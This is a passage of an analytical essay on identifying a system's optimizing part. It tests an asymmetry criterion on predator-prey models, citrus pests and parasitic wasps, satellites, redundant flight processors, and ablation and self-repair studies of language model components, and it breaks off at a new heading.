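It has a resting point at x = 1 and y = 1.5, but the slightest disturbance makes the populations spiral away from it. They settle into a single cycle, in which the prey range from roughly 0.15 to 3.1 and each round takes about 13 time units. The populations approach this cycle from both inside and outside, so it is a true limit cycle, unlike the satellite's orbit.

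Suppose a disease cuts the prey population from its peak of 3.1 to 0.16. The predator population is about 0.9 at that moment, and the undisturbed cycle would reach the same combination of 0.16 prey and 0.9 predators about six time units later. The disease has therefore moved the system nearly half a cycle ahead. Both populations keep the same highs and lows, but their peaks come about six time units early from then on.

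If the target is the cycle as a whole, the system corrects this disturbance and almost any other that leaves both species alive, whichever species it affects. If the target is the state the undisturbed system would be in at that moment, the system doesn't correct the disturbance at all. Bostock's freezing test compares the disturbed and undisturbed runs moment by moment, so it would show a permanent difference even though the cycle is intact. If the target is the resting point, nothing brings the system there.

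In this version of the model, the populations settle at the resting point if there is enough food for the habitat to support between 1 and 3 units of prey, and they cycle if it supports more. Michael Rosenzweig named this effect the paradox of enrichment in 1971, because feeding the prey makes both populations less secure. *Stability of A Coevolving Host-parasite System Peaks at Intermediate Productivity*, a laboratory study of bacteria and the viruses that infect them, provides some support for the model. Both populations changed more from one transfer to the next with a high supply of resources than with an intermediate one, and the viruses died out with a low supply. But the swings shrank over time at both of the higher levels, and the bacteria and viruses were evolving in response to each other, which the model leaves out.

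### Lasting changes single out the predators

In the model with a limit on the prey and predators that never get full, let r be the growth rate of the prey and m the death rate of the predators:

x' = x(r(1 − x/4) − y)

y' = y(x − m)

The number of predators is steady only when x = m. The first equation then gives y = r(1 − m/4), provided m is below 4. The table shows where the populations settle after five lasting changes.

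| Lasting change | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1, m = 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Prey growth doubles | 1 | 1.5 |
| Prey growth halves | 1 | 0.375 |
| Habitat supports 8 units of prey instead of 4 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Predator death rate rises to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| Predator death rate falls to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Let A be the predators and B the prey. If the target is the old number of prey, the system corrects all three changes to the prey and neither change to the predators. Then r_B is 100% and r_A is 0%, so the predators are the optimizing part. But if the target is the old number of predators, r_A and r_B are both 0%, because every change in the table moves the number of predators. With this target, the system doesn't correct lasting changes to either part, even though it converges.

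In the original model without a limit, changing the target reverses the conclusion. The equations become x' = x(r − y) and y' = y(x − m). The populations cycle, but their averages are fixed. The logarithm of y grows at the rate x − m and returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so x must average m. By the same argument, y averages r. Each population's average therefore depends only on a property of the other population. An investigator interested in the average number of prey would identify the predators as the optimizing part, and one interested in the average number of predators would identify the prey. Using these averages as targets goes beyond Flint's definition, because a long-run average isn't a set of states.

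Volterra developed the model to explain an observation by the biologist Umberto D'Ancona that predatory fish made up a larger share of the Adriatic catch during the First World War, when there was less fishing. Fishing lowers the prey's growth rate r and raises the predators' death rate m. If it removes fish of both kinds at a rate of 0.2, the average populations are 1.2 prey and 0.8 predators, so predators make up 40% of the fish. When fishing stops, both averages return to 1 and the predators' share rises to 50%.

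The predators hold the number of prey fixed only if the predators' growth depends on the prey alone. If the predators also interfere with each other, so that y' = y(x − 1 − 0.2y), the prey settle at 1.14 when r = 1, and doubling r raises this to 1.27. Krstic's harvester makes the system correct pulses, but it also makes the number of prey depend much more strongly on their growth rate. With his rule the populations settle at x = r and y = r, so doubling r doubles the number of prey.

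### Wasps and scale insects

California red scale is an insect pest of citrus trees. Luck's *Biological Control of California Red Scale* reports that it reached southern California between 1868 and 1875, and that growers and researchers later introduced 52 species of predators and parasites to control it. Eight of these became established. The most effective was *Aphytis melinus*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on the scale insects. In parts of southern California, the density of scale is about 1/200 of what it would be without natural enemies.

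Murdoch, Briggs and Swarbrick (2005), in *Host Suppression and Stability in a Parasitoid-Host System*, tested how the wasps respond to an outbreak. They enclosed lemon trees in fine mesh and added young scale insects to four of them over about three months. The wasps multiplied roughly 100-fold. Two months after the additions stopped, the density of scale was almost the same as on undisturbed trees, and it varied little afterward. They ran the experiment three times and got the same result each time.

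In an earlier experiment, researchers also disturbed the wasps by spraying a tree with the insecticide DDT, which killed the wasps but not the scale, and the scale multiplied rapidly. *Cottony cushion scale, vedalia and DDT in central California* (DeBach, 1947) describes how another citrus pest similarly broke out again after DDT wiped out the beetle and the fly that had kept it down.

These results may not show the asymmetry the criterion requires, because the two disturbances differed in duration. The system corrects an increase in the pest, while killing the pest's enemies causes an outbreak. But adding scale was a pulse, whereas DDT remains on the tree and keeps killing wasps. The scale on the sprayed tree did return to its normal density more than three years after its peak, and the remaining DDT probably caused the delay. So the system may also correct a brief loss of wasps, as the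 model with a limit on the prey predicts for pulses.

The model also explains how insecticides can make a pest problem worse. Suppose a spray kills only the pest, at a rate of 0.2. The pest still settles at 1, and the predators fall from 0.75 to 0.55. If the spray kills both species at that rate, the pest rises to 1.2 and the predators fall to 0.5. Luck reports that synthetic insecticides in citrus groves kill the pests' natural enemies along with the pests, and sometimes cause outbreaks of the pests they were meant to control.

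The simple model also underestimates how quickly the swings die out. If the scale's natural limit is 200 times its present density, competition among the scale insects is far too weak to dampen the swings quickly. Without wasps, the scale can roughly triple in one generation, and at that growth rate the model predicts that swings would take about 250 generations to halve. On the lemon trees, the outbreak was over within about one generation.

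A more detailed simulation by the same team, which reproduced the course of the outbreak, suggests that two facts explain the difference. The wasps develop about three times as fast as the scale, and they can't attack adult female scale. The protected adults keep the wasps from destroying nearly all their food, which would cause large population swings. The simulated wasps kept the scale below one insect per 100 square centimeters even when the experimenters doubled the scale's fertility, the wasps' development time, or the wasps' rate of attack. The wasps lost control when they took four times as long to develop, and also when the scale's protected stage was only a quarter as long.

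If the target is a density below one insect per 100 square centimeters, the simulated system therefore tolerates moderate lasting changes to either species and fails after large changes to either. By the criterion, neither species is the optimizing part. This fits how the species behave, since the wasps respond to an increase in scale insects, but a feature of the scale insects keeps that response from being excessive. In the simple model, both species also contribute to stability. The predators' death rate determines the level at which the prey population settles, and competition among the prey stops the swings.

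A predator can also be present without controlling its prey. Luck notes that the same wasp lives in California's San Joaquin Valley without keeping the scale low enough for growers. He attributes this to cold winters, which leave most of the scale at the same stage of life. In spring, a large group becomes suitable for the wasps' eggs while the weather is still too cool for the wasps to search, so that group escapes them. Whether the wasps control the scale therefore depends on the climate, which is not part of either population.

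### Why observation alone can mislead

Checking whether a predator kills a larger share of its prey when they are more numerous requires no disturbance, but it may not reveal a predator that regulates its prey. Murdoch, Luck and colleagues, in *Regulation of an Insect Population Under Biological-Control*, studied red scale in a grapefruit grove in 1984 and 1985. The scale was about 100 times denser on the inner bark, where it was partly protected from wasps, than on the outside of the trees. The researchers found no sign that wasps or other enemies killed a larger share when the scale had become denser, either at once or after a delay, though such patterns are hard to detect.

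That is less surprising if the regulation works well. In a room with a good heater, the temperature hardly varies, so the records contain little evidence that the heater responds to it. The number of scale insects was also fairly steady, and the wasps' response became obvious only when somebody created an outbreak.

A steady population can also have other causes. In *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues (2007) describe systems in which some of the prey have a genetic defense against predators and the others grow faster. The two kinds rise and fall in turn and almost exactly offset each other, so the total number of prey stays nearly constant even though the predators strongly affect them. Yoshida and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen when the defense is effective but slows growth only slightly. An investigator who chose total prey as the target could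 easily miss the evolution that keeps it steady.

### What happens when the prey get more food

According to the table of lasting changes, feeding the prey should increase only the predators, which laboratory experiments can test. In a community of bacteria and the single-celled predator *Tetrahymena thermophila*, *The relative importance of competition and predation* found that predators reduced the number of prey at all three resource levels, but that prey became more numerous with each increase in resources. Predators were scarcer at the lowest level than at the other two, where their numbers did not differ detectably. These results contradict perfect correction and are closer to the model in which predators get in each other's way. But the predators declined throughout the experiment, so the populations hadn't reached the settled levels that the prediction is about.

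*Complex Trophic Interactions in an Acidophilic Microbial Community* shows how much the result can depend on the species. When the experimenters supplied 100,000 algal cells per milliliter instead of 5,000, one consumer of the algae, *Cephalodella*, increased from 1.5 to 382 per milliliter. Another, *Actinophrys sol*, stayed between 1.4 and 2.9 over the whole range. Anyone who tested the prediction on *Actinophrys* alone would conclude that more food barely affects the consumers.

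In another part of that study, *Actinophrys* nearly wiped out a smaller organism, *Urosomoida*, in six to eight days. Without the predator, *Urosomoida* grew at a rate of 0.36 per day, enough to multiply about twelvefold in a week. The predator strongly suppressed its prey but did not hold it at any particular level. Strong suppression is therefore evidence of regulation only if the prey also recover after falling below their usual number.

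### Is the predator really a regulator?

The predators can be called the optimizing part because they resemble the controller in the heated room in a precise way, even though foxes eat rabbits out of hunger and not to keep the number of rabbits at m. The logarithm of y grows at the rate x − m, so it is a running total of how far the prey have been above m, like the heater's total I. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) calls this design integral feedback, and one of the variants it lists has a running total that affects its own growth rate, as a population does when its growth is proportional to its size.

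The freezing test gives the same result when the disturbance is lasting. If the prey's growth doubles while the number of predators is held at 0.75, the prey settle at 2.5. If the predators can multiply, the prey return to 1. In this sense the predators do regulate the prey, and knowing this is useful to a grower who has to decide between killing scale insects and protecting wasps.

The same mathematics applies to cases where the word "regulator" is harder to accept. Krstic points out that his equations are essentially those of an epidemic, with susceptible people as the prey and infected people as the predators. An infection spreads while the number of susceptible people is above a threshold and declines while it is below. In a simple model with a steady supply of births, the infection keeps returning the number of susceptible people to that threshold, and a higher birth rate increases infections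 but not the number of susceptible people. By the criterion, the infected population is the optimizing part of this system, although few people would say that measles tries to keep the number of susceptible children constant.

Whether this is a false positive depends on what the criterion is meant to find. If an optimizing part is whatever adjusts to keep the target where it is, this is not a false positive, since infections do that. Flint's definition doesn't require intentions either. But it is a false positive if the investigator is looking for an agent, or for a part whose design or history explains why this target matters. Natural selection favors predators that leave more offspring, and the constant number of prey is a side effect of their breaking even at m. The investigator chose the number of prey as the target, and the test can't show that the predators chose it too.

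### The same satellite with two targets

Whether Flint's satellite counts as an optimizing system also depends on the target. Many satellites have thrusters that bring them back to their orbit. Drag from the thin air also gradually brings down a satellite in a low orbit.

Suppose a satellite at 400 kilometers would fall within two years without its thrusters, and it carries enough fuel to stay up for 20 years. The table compares the target of being at 400 kilometers after five years with the target of being on the ground within 100 years.

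| Change | At 400 km after five years? | On the ground within 100 years? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Drag doubles | Yes, using fuel twice as fast | Yes, sooner |
| Drag disappears | Yes | No |
| Thrusters fail | No | Yes, sooner |

The thrusters are the optimizing part when the target is the orbit, and drag is one of the disturbances they correct. When the target is the ground, drag brings the satellite down and the thrusters only delay it. Switching off the thrusters or giving them ten more years of fuel doesn't stop the satellite from coming down, but removing the air does. The deadline also matters, because the same satellite can reach the orbit first and the ground later.

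Billiard balls can likewise become an optimizing system if the target changes. On a table with pockets and almost no friction, most moving balls would eventually drop into a pocket, and pushing a ball off course would usually only delay this. A few paths on a frictionless table repeat forever without meeting a pocket, so the basin for this target leaves out some starting states. Friction is a disturbance here, because it can stop a ball before it reaches a pocket. If the target is instead that all the balls stop moving, friction brings the system to it.

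## Parts that are needed but do not steer

Damaging a part can stop the correction even if the part doesn't contain the correcting mechanism. For example, a person needs a working liver to earn money, but nobody would say that the liver is trying to get rich. Daniel Filan raised this case against Yudkowsky's definition of optimization, and *The ground of optimization* adds the example of a fuel pump, which a car needs in order to move. A robot's battery is similar. A valley that guides a rolling ball to its lowest point also meets the asymmetry criterion, although it's less obvious that this is a mistake.

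### Four parts that meet the criterion

In each row of the table, A is the part in question and B is everything else in the system.

| Part A | Target | A change to B that the system corrects | A change to A that it doesn't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's liver | At least $10,000 in the bank by the end of the year | A thief takes $1,000 | A disease destroys the liver |
| A car's fuel pump | The car is at a certain address | Someone moves the car to another street | The pump seizes up |
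| A robot's battery | The vase is on a certain shelf | Someone moves the vase | The battery goes flat |
| The valley | The ball is within 10 centimeters of the original low point | Someone moves the ball up the slope | Someone tilts the ground |

The $10,000 is necessary because the criterion needs a definite line between success and failure, and Flint describes the person's target only as a high bank balance, with no upper limit.

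The shares can be calculated for the valley. Suppose the ground at a horizontal distance of x meters from the low point is x²/20 meters higher, so the sides rise 5 meters over a distance of 10. A ball released anywhere within 10 meters ends up at the low point, so r_B is 100%. Tilting the ground by a slope s moves the low point by 10s meters. If the investigator tries slopes spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, only those between −0.01 and 0.01 keep the low point within 10 centimeters of its old position, so r_A is 5%. By the criterion, the valley is the optimizing part and the ball is the optimized part.

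One could object that these tests disturb too little of B. When the battery is A, B includes the robot's processor as well as the vase, and the system doesn't correct damage to the processor. If the investigator spread the disturbances over all of B, r_B would fall and the criterion would be inconclusive.

But the processor wouldn't qualify on its own either, because B would then include the battery. Only the whole robot would qualify, and if it ran on mains electricity, the optimizing part would have to include the power station. Testing all of B therefore finds everything the vase's return depends on, without showing which of those things steer.

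### Should we stop asking about parts?

As with the tree, Flint asks only about the whole system. He argues that asking whether the fuel pump is the car's "engine of locomotion" wrongly assumes that one part is uniquely responsible for the car's motion. He applies this even to systems that divide roughly into two parts. When a robot moves a ball, the robot may be the optimizing part, but he doesn't expect a meaningful answer to whether every component inside the robot is optimizing.

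This avoids the false positives but discards useful information. Suppose a robot keeps delivering vases to the wrong room. Its owner could replace the battery or change the destination in its memory, and only the second would help. The robot and its surroundings are an optimizing system before and after either change, so asking whether the whole system is optimizing doesn't help the owner choose.

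Flint's comparison with a planet and a star is also less apt for the liver than for two identical drones. The planet and the star attract each other by the same law, so it's hard to find a difference in kind between their contributions, but the liver and the brain contribute to a person's income in very different ways. And a car does have a part that turns fuel into motion, the engine, which a mechanic can distinguish from the pump even though the car needs both. The mechanic asks what each part does, which is a narrower question than which part is responsible for the motion. Narrower questions about the parts may likewise replace "is this the optimizer?" better than a question about the whole would.

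### Components and background conditions

Philosophers of science face a related problem in defining which parts of an organism or machine belong to the mechanism for one of its activities. Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism if changing what the part does changes the activity, and changing the activity changes what the part does. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) write in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver wanted to separate a mechanism's components from background conditions and from side effects that contribute nothing. For example, blood flow in the brain increases during a mental task, but preventing the increase doesn't stop the person from doing the task, so the increase isn't part of the mechanism.

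Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of *C. elegans*, a small worm that backs away when something touches its head. To test whether a touch-sensitive neuron is part of the mechanism behind this response, an experimenter can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, and can touch the worm's head and see whether the neuron fires. If both manipulations have an effect, the neuron is a component. If neither does, it is irrelevant. If only one does, the test is inconclusive.

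The fuel pump and the battery pass this test. A car stops if its pump fails, and the pump delivers more fuel when the car accelerates. A robot stops without its battery, and the battery delivers more current when the robot lifts something. The liver and the valley don't clearly pass. A liver works much the same way whether its owner is at work or on vacation, and a rolling ball doesn't change the valley.

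Craver and colleagues discuss the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Much like the valley, it is needed for the bicycle to work, but pedaling doesn't change it. They still consider it part of the mechanism, as a stable structure that the activity requires.

Mutual manipulability therefore doesn't remove the false positives, because a part can belong to a mechanism without steering anything. It confirms that the pump and the battery are components of their mechanisms and leaves the other two undecided.

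The main objection to Craver's test is that nobody can carry out the second manipulation as he defined it. He required ideal interventions, which change one thing and affect another only through it. But the worm's retreat consists of the activity of its parts, so an experimenter can't change the retreat first and then wait for the parts to respond. Craver and colleagues reply that the experimenter changes the input, by touching the head, and then records both the neuron and the final movement. They revised the test accordingly and present it as sufficient, but not necessary, for showing that something is a component. Baumgartner and Casini object that failing the revised test shows nothing about a part, which seriously limits its use for excluding parts such as livers and batteries.

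### Can a change to the part relocate the target?

Cutting a wire can disable Flint's ball-moving robot, whereas flipping a sign in its code can give it a new target. This suggests the criterion should also require some small change to the optimizing part to make the system converge on a different target as reliably as before. The heated room's set-point meets this condition.

To tell whether a change has given the system a new target or only stopped it from reaching the old one, the investigator has to run the changed system from several starting states. Suppose the robot used to bring the vase to the same shelf from each of ten starting places. With a flat battery, the vase stays wherever it starts, so the ten trials end in ten different places. With a new destination in the robot's memory, all ten end at the new destination. The battery therefore fails the added condition. The fuel pump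 fails it too, since no change to the pump would reliably send the car to a different address. A diseased liver may leave its owner poorer, but how much poorer depends on the owner's job and savings, so the disease doesn't give the person a new target.

However, the battery can pass the test in a slightly different system. With the flipped sign, Flint's robot takes the ball to the highest point. If its battery goes flat, gravity brings the ball back to the lowest point from anywhere in the valley, just as flipping the sign back would. Similarly, unplugging the heater makes the heated room settle at the outside temperature, whatever its temperature was before. Whether a loss of power counts as failure or relocation depends on what the rest of the system does by itself.

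In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) doubt that Flint's idea of giving a system a new target can identify an agent's decisions in a causal model, because intervening on almost any variable changes the probabilities of the outcomes.

A stricter condition would require that changing the part can give the system many different targets. Suppose the robot's memory stores the destination as one of 256 squares on a grid. Changing the memory can then select any of 256 targets (8 bits), while changing the battery can select at most two, one with power and one without (1 bit).

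The philosopher James Woodward's concept of causal specificity captures this difference. A radio's on/off switch determines only whether there is sound, while its tuning dial determines which station plays. In the ideal case, each state of the cause has a different effect, and every possible effect is produced by some state of the cause. By this standard, the robot's memory is like the dial, and the liver, the pump and the battery are closer to the switch.

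The main objection to using specificity here is that it depends on which effect the investigator chooses. Suppose the target is a speed instead of an address, and the driver keeps the accelerator pressed to the floor. At high speed, the power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of the speed. If the engine's power is proportional to its fuel supply, a pump that delivers half as much fuel lowers the speed by about a fifth, for example from 200 to 159 kilometers per hour. Each rate of flow gives a different speed, so the pump now acts as a dial for speed. A dial also doesn't have to correct disturbances. A simple dimmer gives fine control over a lamp's brightness, but it doesn't compensate for a drop in mains voltage, so the lamp gets darker.

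The valley passes even the stricter condition, because reshaping the ground can put the low point anywhere. Flint says that a microscopic change generally can't relocate this target, which is true of the valley described above. Moving the low point by one meter while keeping the shape of the sides would require moving 5 cubic meters of earth for each meter of the valley's length.

But the effort depends on how steep the valley is. If the sides rise only 5 centimeters over the same 10 meters, tilting the ground by one millimeter per meter moves the low point just as far. Requiring a small change would therefore exclude steep valleys and include shallow ones, though both guide the ball in the same way.

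### Does the part respond to errors?

The second possible condition is that the optimizing part responds to the state of the optimized part. The freezing test checks this by making a part repeat what it did in the undisturbed run.

Suppose a gust turns a car traveling at 30 meters per second by one degree. If the driver's hands repeat their movements from an undisturbed drive, the car drifts sideways at about half a meter per second and, with one meter to spare, leaves its lane after two seconds. If instead the driver is free to steer and the fuel pump repeats its output from the undisturbed drive, the car stays in its lane. The driver's response corrects the car's course, and the pump only has to keep supplying fuel.

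The result for the battery depends on whether the investigator freezes its voltage or its current. A battery keeps its voltage roughly constant, and the robot draws as much current as it needs, perhaps 0.2 amperes while it waits and 2 amperes while it carries a vase. Replacing the battery with a constant-voltage supply makes no difference. But a replacement that repeats the current from the undisturbed run delivers only 0.2 amperes when the robot has to fetch a displaced vase, so the robot can't move, and it looks as if the original battery was responding to the vase.

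The liver can pass the test in a similar way. Someone who has lost money might take night shifts and eat at different times, and if their liver kept to its old daily cycle, it would soon no longer match their meals.

The battery and the liver respond to demand, whatever the demand is for. The battery delivers the same current whether the vase is a meter to the left of the shelf or a meter to the right, while the robot's controller has to send different commands in the two cases. We can therefore require that a part's response depend on the direction of the error. The battery fails this requirement, and so does the liver, which doesn't respond differently to a bank balance that is too low and one that is too high.

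The fuel pump also fails the test when the target is an address, because left and right turns take about the same amount of fuel. Under cruise control, where the target is a speed, the pump delivers more fuel when the car is too slow and less when it is too fast. An investigator who measured only the fuel flow would conclude that the pump responds to the direction of the error. But the car would still hold its speed if the pump were replaced with a constant-pressure supply, so the investigator would then conclude that the pump's response doesn't matter.

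The valley's result also depends on the choice of output. Its shape stays the same wherever the ball goes, so freezing the shape changes nothing. But the valley passes if its output is the sideways push that the ground gives the ball, which changes with the ball's position. If that push were held at zero, its value at the low point, a ball moved three meters up the slope would stay there. The push also has the right direction, toward the low point from either side.

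### Would the part act differently if its actions had other effects?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right, and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that tries to go right gets it 70% of the time. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, a mouse that learns of this will go left. A liver, a fuel pump, a battery or a valley wouldn't adapt this way, so the test excludes them. But it also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which wouldn't change its behavior if its heater began to cool the room. Ashby's homeostat might pass, because it tries new settings after such a reversal. Kenton and colleagues say the thermostat does count as an agent if the system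 includes its designers, since they would have designed it differently for a heater that cools. The battery's designers would presumably have adapted too, so the battery could also count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the test relies on "mechanism variables", which describe how the other variables behave, but doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same model of the mouse with or without them, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

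### Valleys and thermostats

The table shows the results for the original targets, with an ordinary thermostat for comparison. The results for the battery and the pump are based on the assumption that a supply of constant voltage or pressure is a fair replacement.

| Part | Can it give the system many targets? | Does it respond to the direction of the error? | Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? |
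|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | No | No | No |
| Fuel pump | No | No | No |
| Battery | No | No | No |
| Valley | Yes | Yes, if its output is the push on the ball | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |

If we require a steering part both to select among a range of targets and to respond to the direction of the error, we exclude the liver, the pump and the battery but keep the thermostat. We need both conditions because the first alone would let in the dimmer, which can select many levels of brightness but doesn't respond to errors. With only the second, we could let in the pump under cruise control, which may seem to respond to errors but can't select the speed that the car returns to.

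The two conditions don't separate the valley from the thermostat, and adding the third would exclude both. Including the valley may be acceptable, because it does push the ball back toward a place determined by its own shape. To exclude only the valley, one could require amplification. The thermostat's heater has its own power supply, whereas the energy that returns the ball comes from whoever moved it up the slope.

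## Steering parts that survive damage

A liver or a fuel pump can meet the asymmetry criterion without steering anything. The criterion can also miss a steering part that keeps working after damage.

Suppose the crew in Flint's sealed chamber has ten workers, each with a different trade, and the house needs all ten trades. The crew puts back any wall that an intruder removes, but the work stops if any worker falls sick. When one worker at a time falls sick, r_A is 0% and r_B is 100%, so the criterion identifies the crew as the optimizing part. Now suppose the workers pair up and teach each other their trades. When one falls sick, the partner does both jobs and the crew still finishes the house. r_A rises to 100%, and the criterion gives no verdict, although the crew has become better at building the house. The crew still contains the correcting mechanism even though the system corrects disturbances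 to it, so we can't infer from such corrections that the mechanism is elsewhere.

If an investigator makes two workers sick at once, the system corrects the disturbance for 40 of the 45 possible pairs, or 89%. The other five pairs are partners, and losing both partners stops the work. But if a healthy worker can teach a missing trade to another colleague within three days, the crew can lose two partners a week apart and still finish. To stop the work, the investigator would then have to disturb both partners within three days of each other.

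### Three processors that vote

Engineers build the same kind of tolerance into flight computers. Suppose three processors each calculate the steering command, and a voter passes on any command that at least two of them agree on. If each processor fails independently with probability 0.01 per flight, the vote fails only when two or three processors do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about once in 3,400 flights. The table shows how often the system corrects simultaneous failures, assuming that the voter always works.

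| Processors | One fails | Two fail | Three fail | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | – | 0.01 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.00001 |

Disturbing one of three processors shows nothing, and neither does disturbing two of five. Flight records would be just as misleading, because at least one of the three processors fails on about 3% of flights, and the vote still gives the right command on 99% of those flights.

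Testing one component at a time singles out the voter. If the voter fails, no command gets through, so it counts as the optimizing part under the criterion, even though it only passes on the majority's answer.

Finding a change that relocates the target also requires disturbing more than one part, and disturbing them in the same way. Suppose an aircraft's three processors each store its destination as one of 256 airports, and a voter picks the majority. Changing one copy has no effect, because the other two outvote it. Changing two copies to the same new airport sends the aircraft there as reliably as it would have reached the old one. But if the investigator changes two copies at random, they agree only once in 255 tries on average. Otherwise all three copies differ, the voter finds no majority, and the change looks like ordinary damage.

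### Attributing optimization to a region

The Dovetail research group's page *Optimizer* gives a rule that applies to one region at a time. If two states of the system differ only in that region, and the system optimizes from one but not the other, this is good evidence that the region is an optimizer.

For a single processor, the answer depends on the other two. The processor affects the outcome only when exactly one of the others works, which happens on about 2% of flights. This dependence fits the page's point that a region may stop producing optimization when its environment changes. The robustness measure suggested there is how much change in its environment an optimizer can tolerate.

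When all three processors start out working, any two of them together satisfy the rule. So does the entire aircraft, because two states that differ only in two processors also differ only within the aircraft. Choosing the smallest region that satisfies the rule would exclude the aircraft but still leave three equally small pairs of processors.

The rule may not be sufficient, according to the page, because one could construct a system in which changing any single part leads to optimization but changing several parts doesn't. The heater wired in reverse is an example, because swapping the wires or reversing the controller's sign fixes it, but doing both doesn't. Under the rule, the wires and the controller therefore each count as an optimizer.

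The page also mentions a related phenomenon, synergistic information, which several variables carry together but not separately. If each of the heater's two signs is equally likely to be right or reversed, knowing one sign provides 0 bits about whether the heater corrects errors, and knowing both provides 1 bit. The processors are misleading in a different way, because changing one has no effect but changing two does.

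### The number of combinations

An investigator would have to test every combination of components to rule out such surprises. A system with n components has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 7 for three processors and 1,023 for ten workers. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads and so about 2.2 × 10^43 subsets of heads. Testing only pairs of heads would take 10,296 experiments, but would miss three heads that can replace one another.

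If extra damage never helps the system, an experimenter can use a shortcut that takes n + 1 tests. The experimenter disables all n components and checks that the system fails, then restores them one at a time, disabling a component again if restoring it makes the system work. With the components that remain disabled at the end, the system fails, but restoring any one of them would make it work.

With three processors, this takes four tests and finds only one of the three critical pairs. It is unreliable for the heater, where a second reversal undoes the first. It also finds sets of parts that the system needs, whether or not they steer.

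### Removing parts of a language model

Language models allow much more thorough tests than crews or aircraft, because an experimenter can disable any component and repeat the run exactly. These models predict the next word of a text using a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the final sum determines a score for every possible next word. Most layers contain a block of neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

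In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a 32-layer model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output for other prompts. At middle layers, this lowered the score of the word that the intact model preferred, but the rest of the model made up for about 70% of the loss. A later attention layer contributed more to that word's score, and late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score, lowered it less.

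The experiment therefore showed that one output, the score of a single word, partly recovered. It did not show the model moving toward the truth, because the measure would treat a wrong word the same way if the model preferred it. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the layer that produces the answer in the intact model is responsible for it, or the parts that compensate, but they leave the question open.

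Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes removing a head raised the score, so it isn't safe to assume that extra damage never helps these models.

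Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from a step that rescales the running sum to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the sum, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. This offsets some of the loss without any component taking over the missing head's work.

Removing parts together gives clearer evidence of backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which John gives a drink to someone and the right answer is Mary. They measured the margin between the two names' scores. Removing three attention heads that write the right name into the output lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

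Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by first removing the three main heads and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters than before. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 remaining heads. The method ranked a known backup above another head in 94% of comparisons, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in an intact model.

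They also ran a version of the freezing test. After removing the three main heads, they fixed the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been limiting the drop.

However, the investigator has to know the main heads in advance. In 12 tests on other sets of heads and prompts, the method's ranking agreed only weakly with the measured repair (average rank agreement 0.12). The main experiment also showed only that a correct output survived. The model scores the names in a single pass and cannot later correct a wrong choice.

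### Spare parts or standing opposition?

Calling these heads backups suggests that they are idle until something else fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed the neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component followed a straight line,

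E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed number. If γ is negative, the component works against the signal all the time, and its contribution to the right verdict rises as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three strengths predicted the responses at half strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

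Such opposition can look like repair. Suppose one layer adds 1 to a score, and a later layer always subtracts 40% of whatever the earlier one added, leaving a score of 0.6. Removing the earlier layer lowers the score by 0.6 instead of 1, so by Rushing and Nanda's measure there is self-repair of 0.4. But the score is now 0, and nothing has restored it. The freezing test is also misleading here. A frozen later layer would keep subtracting 0.4 after the removal, and the score would fall to −0.4. The later layer's normal response therefore appears to reduce the damage, with a G of 0.7.

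In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighboring layers in intact models partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between neighboring outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern doesn't explain the backups that Gong and colleagues studied. However, Ahmad and colleagues studied the same name task in GPT-2 small and found that seven of the ten heads they could test respond in proportion to the lost signal.

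A proportional response can still be a correction. The heated room's controller also responds in proportion to the error, whether or not there has been a breakdown. But the controller compares the temperature with 20 degrees, whereas the opposing components work against the signal even when it supports the right verdict.

### Pushing a model off course

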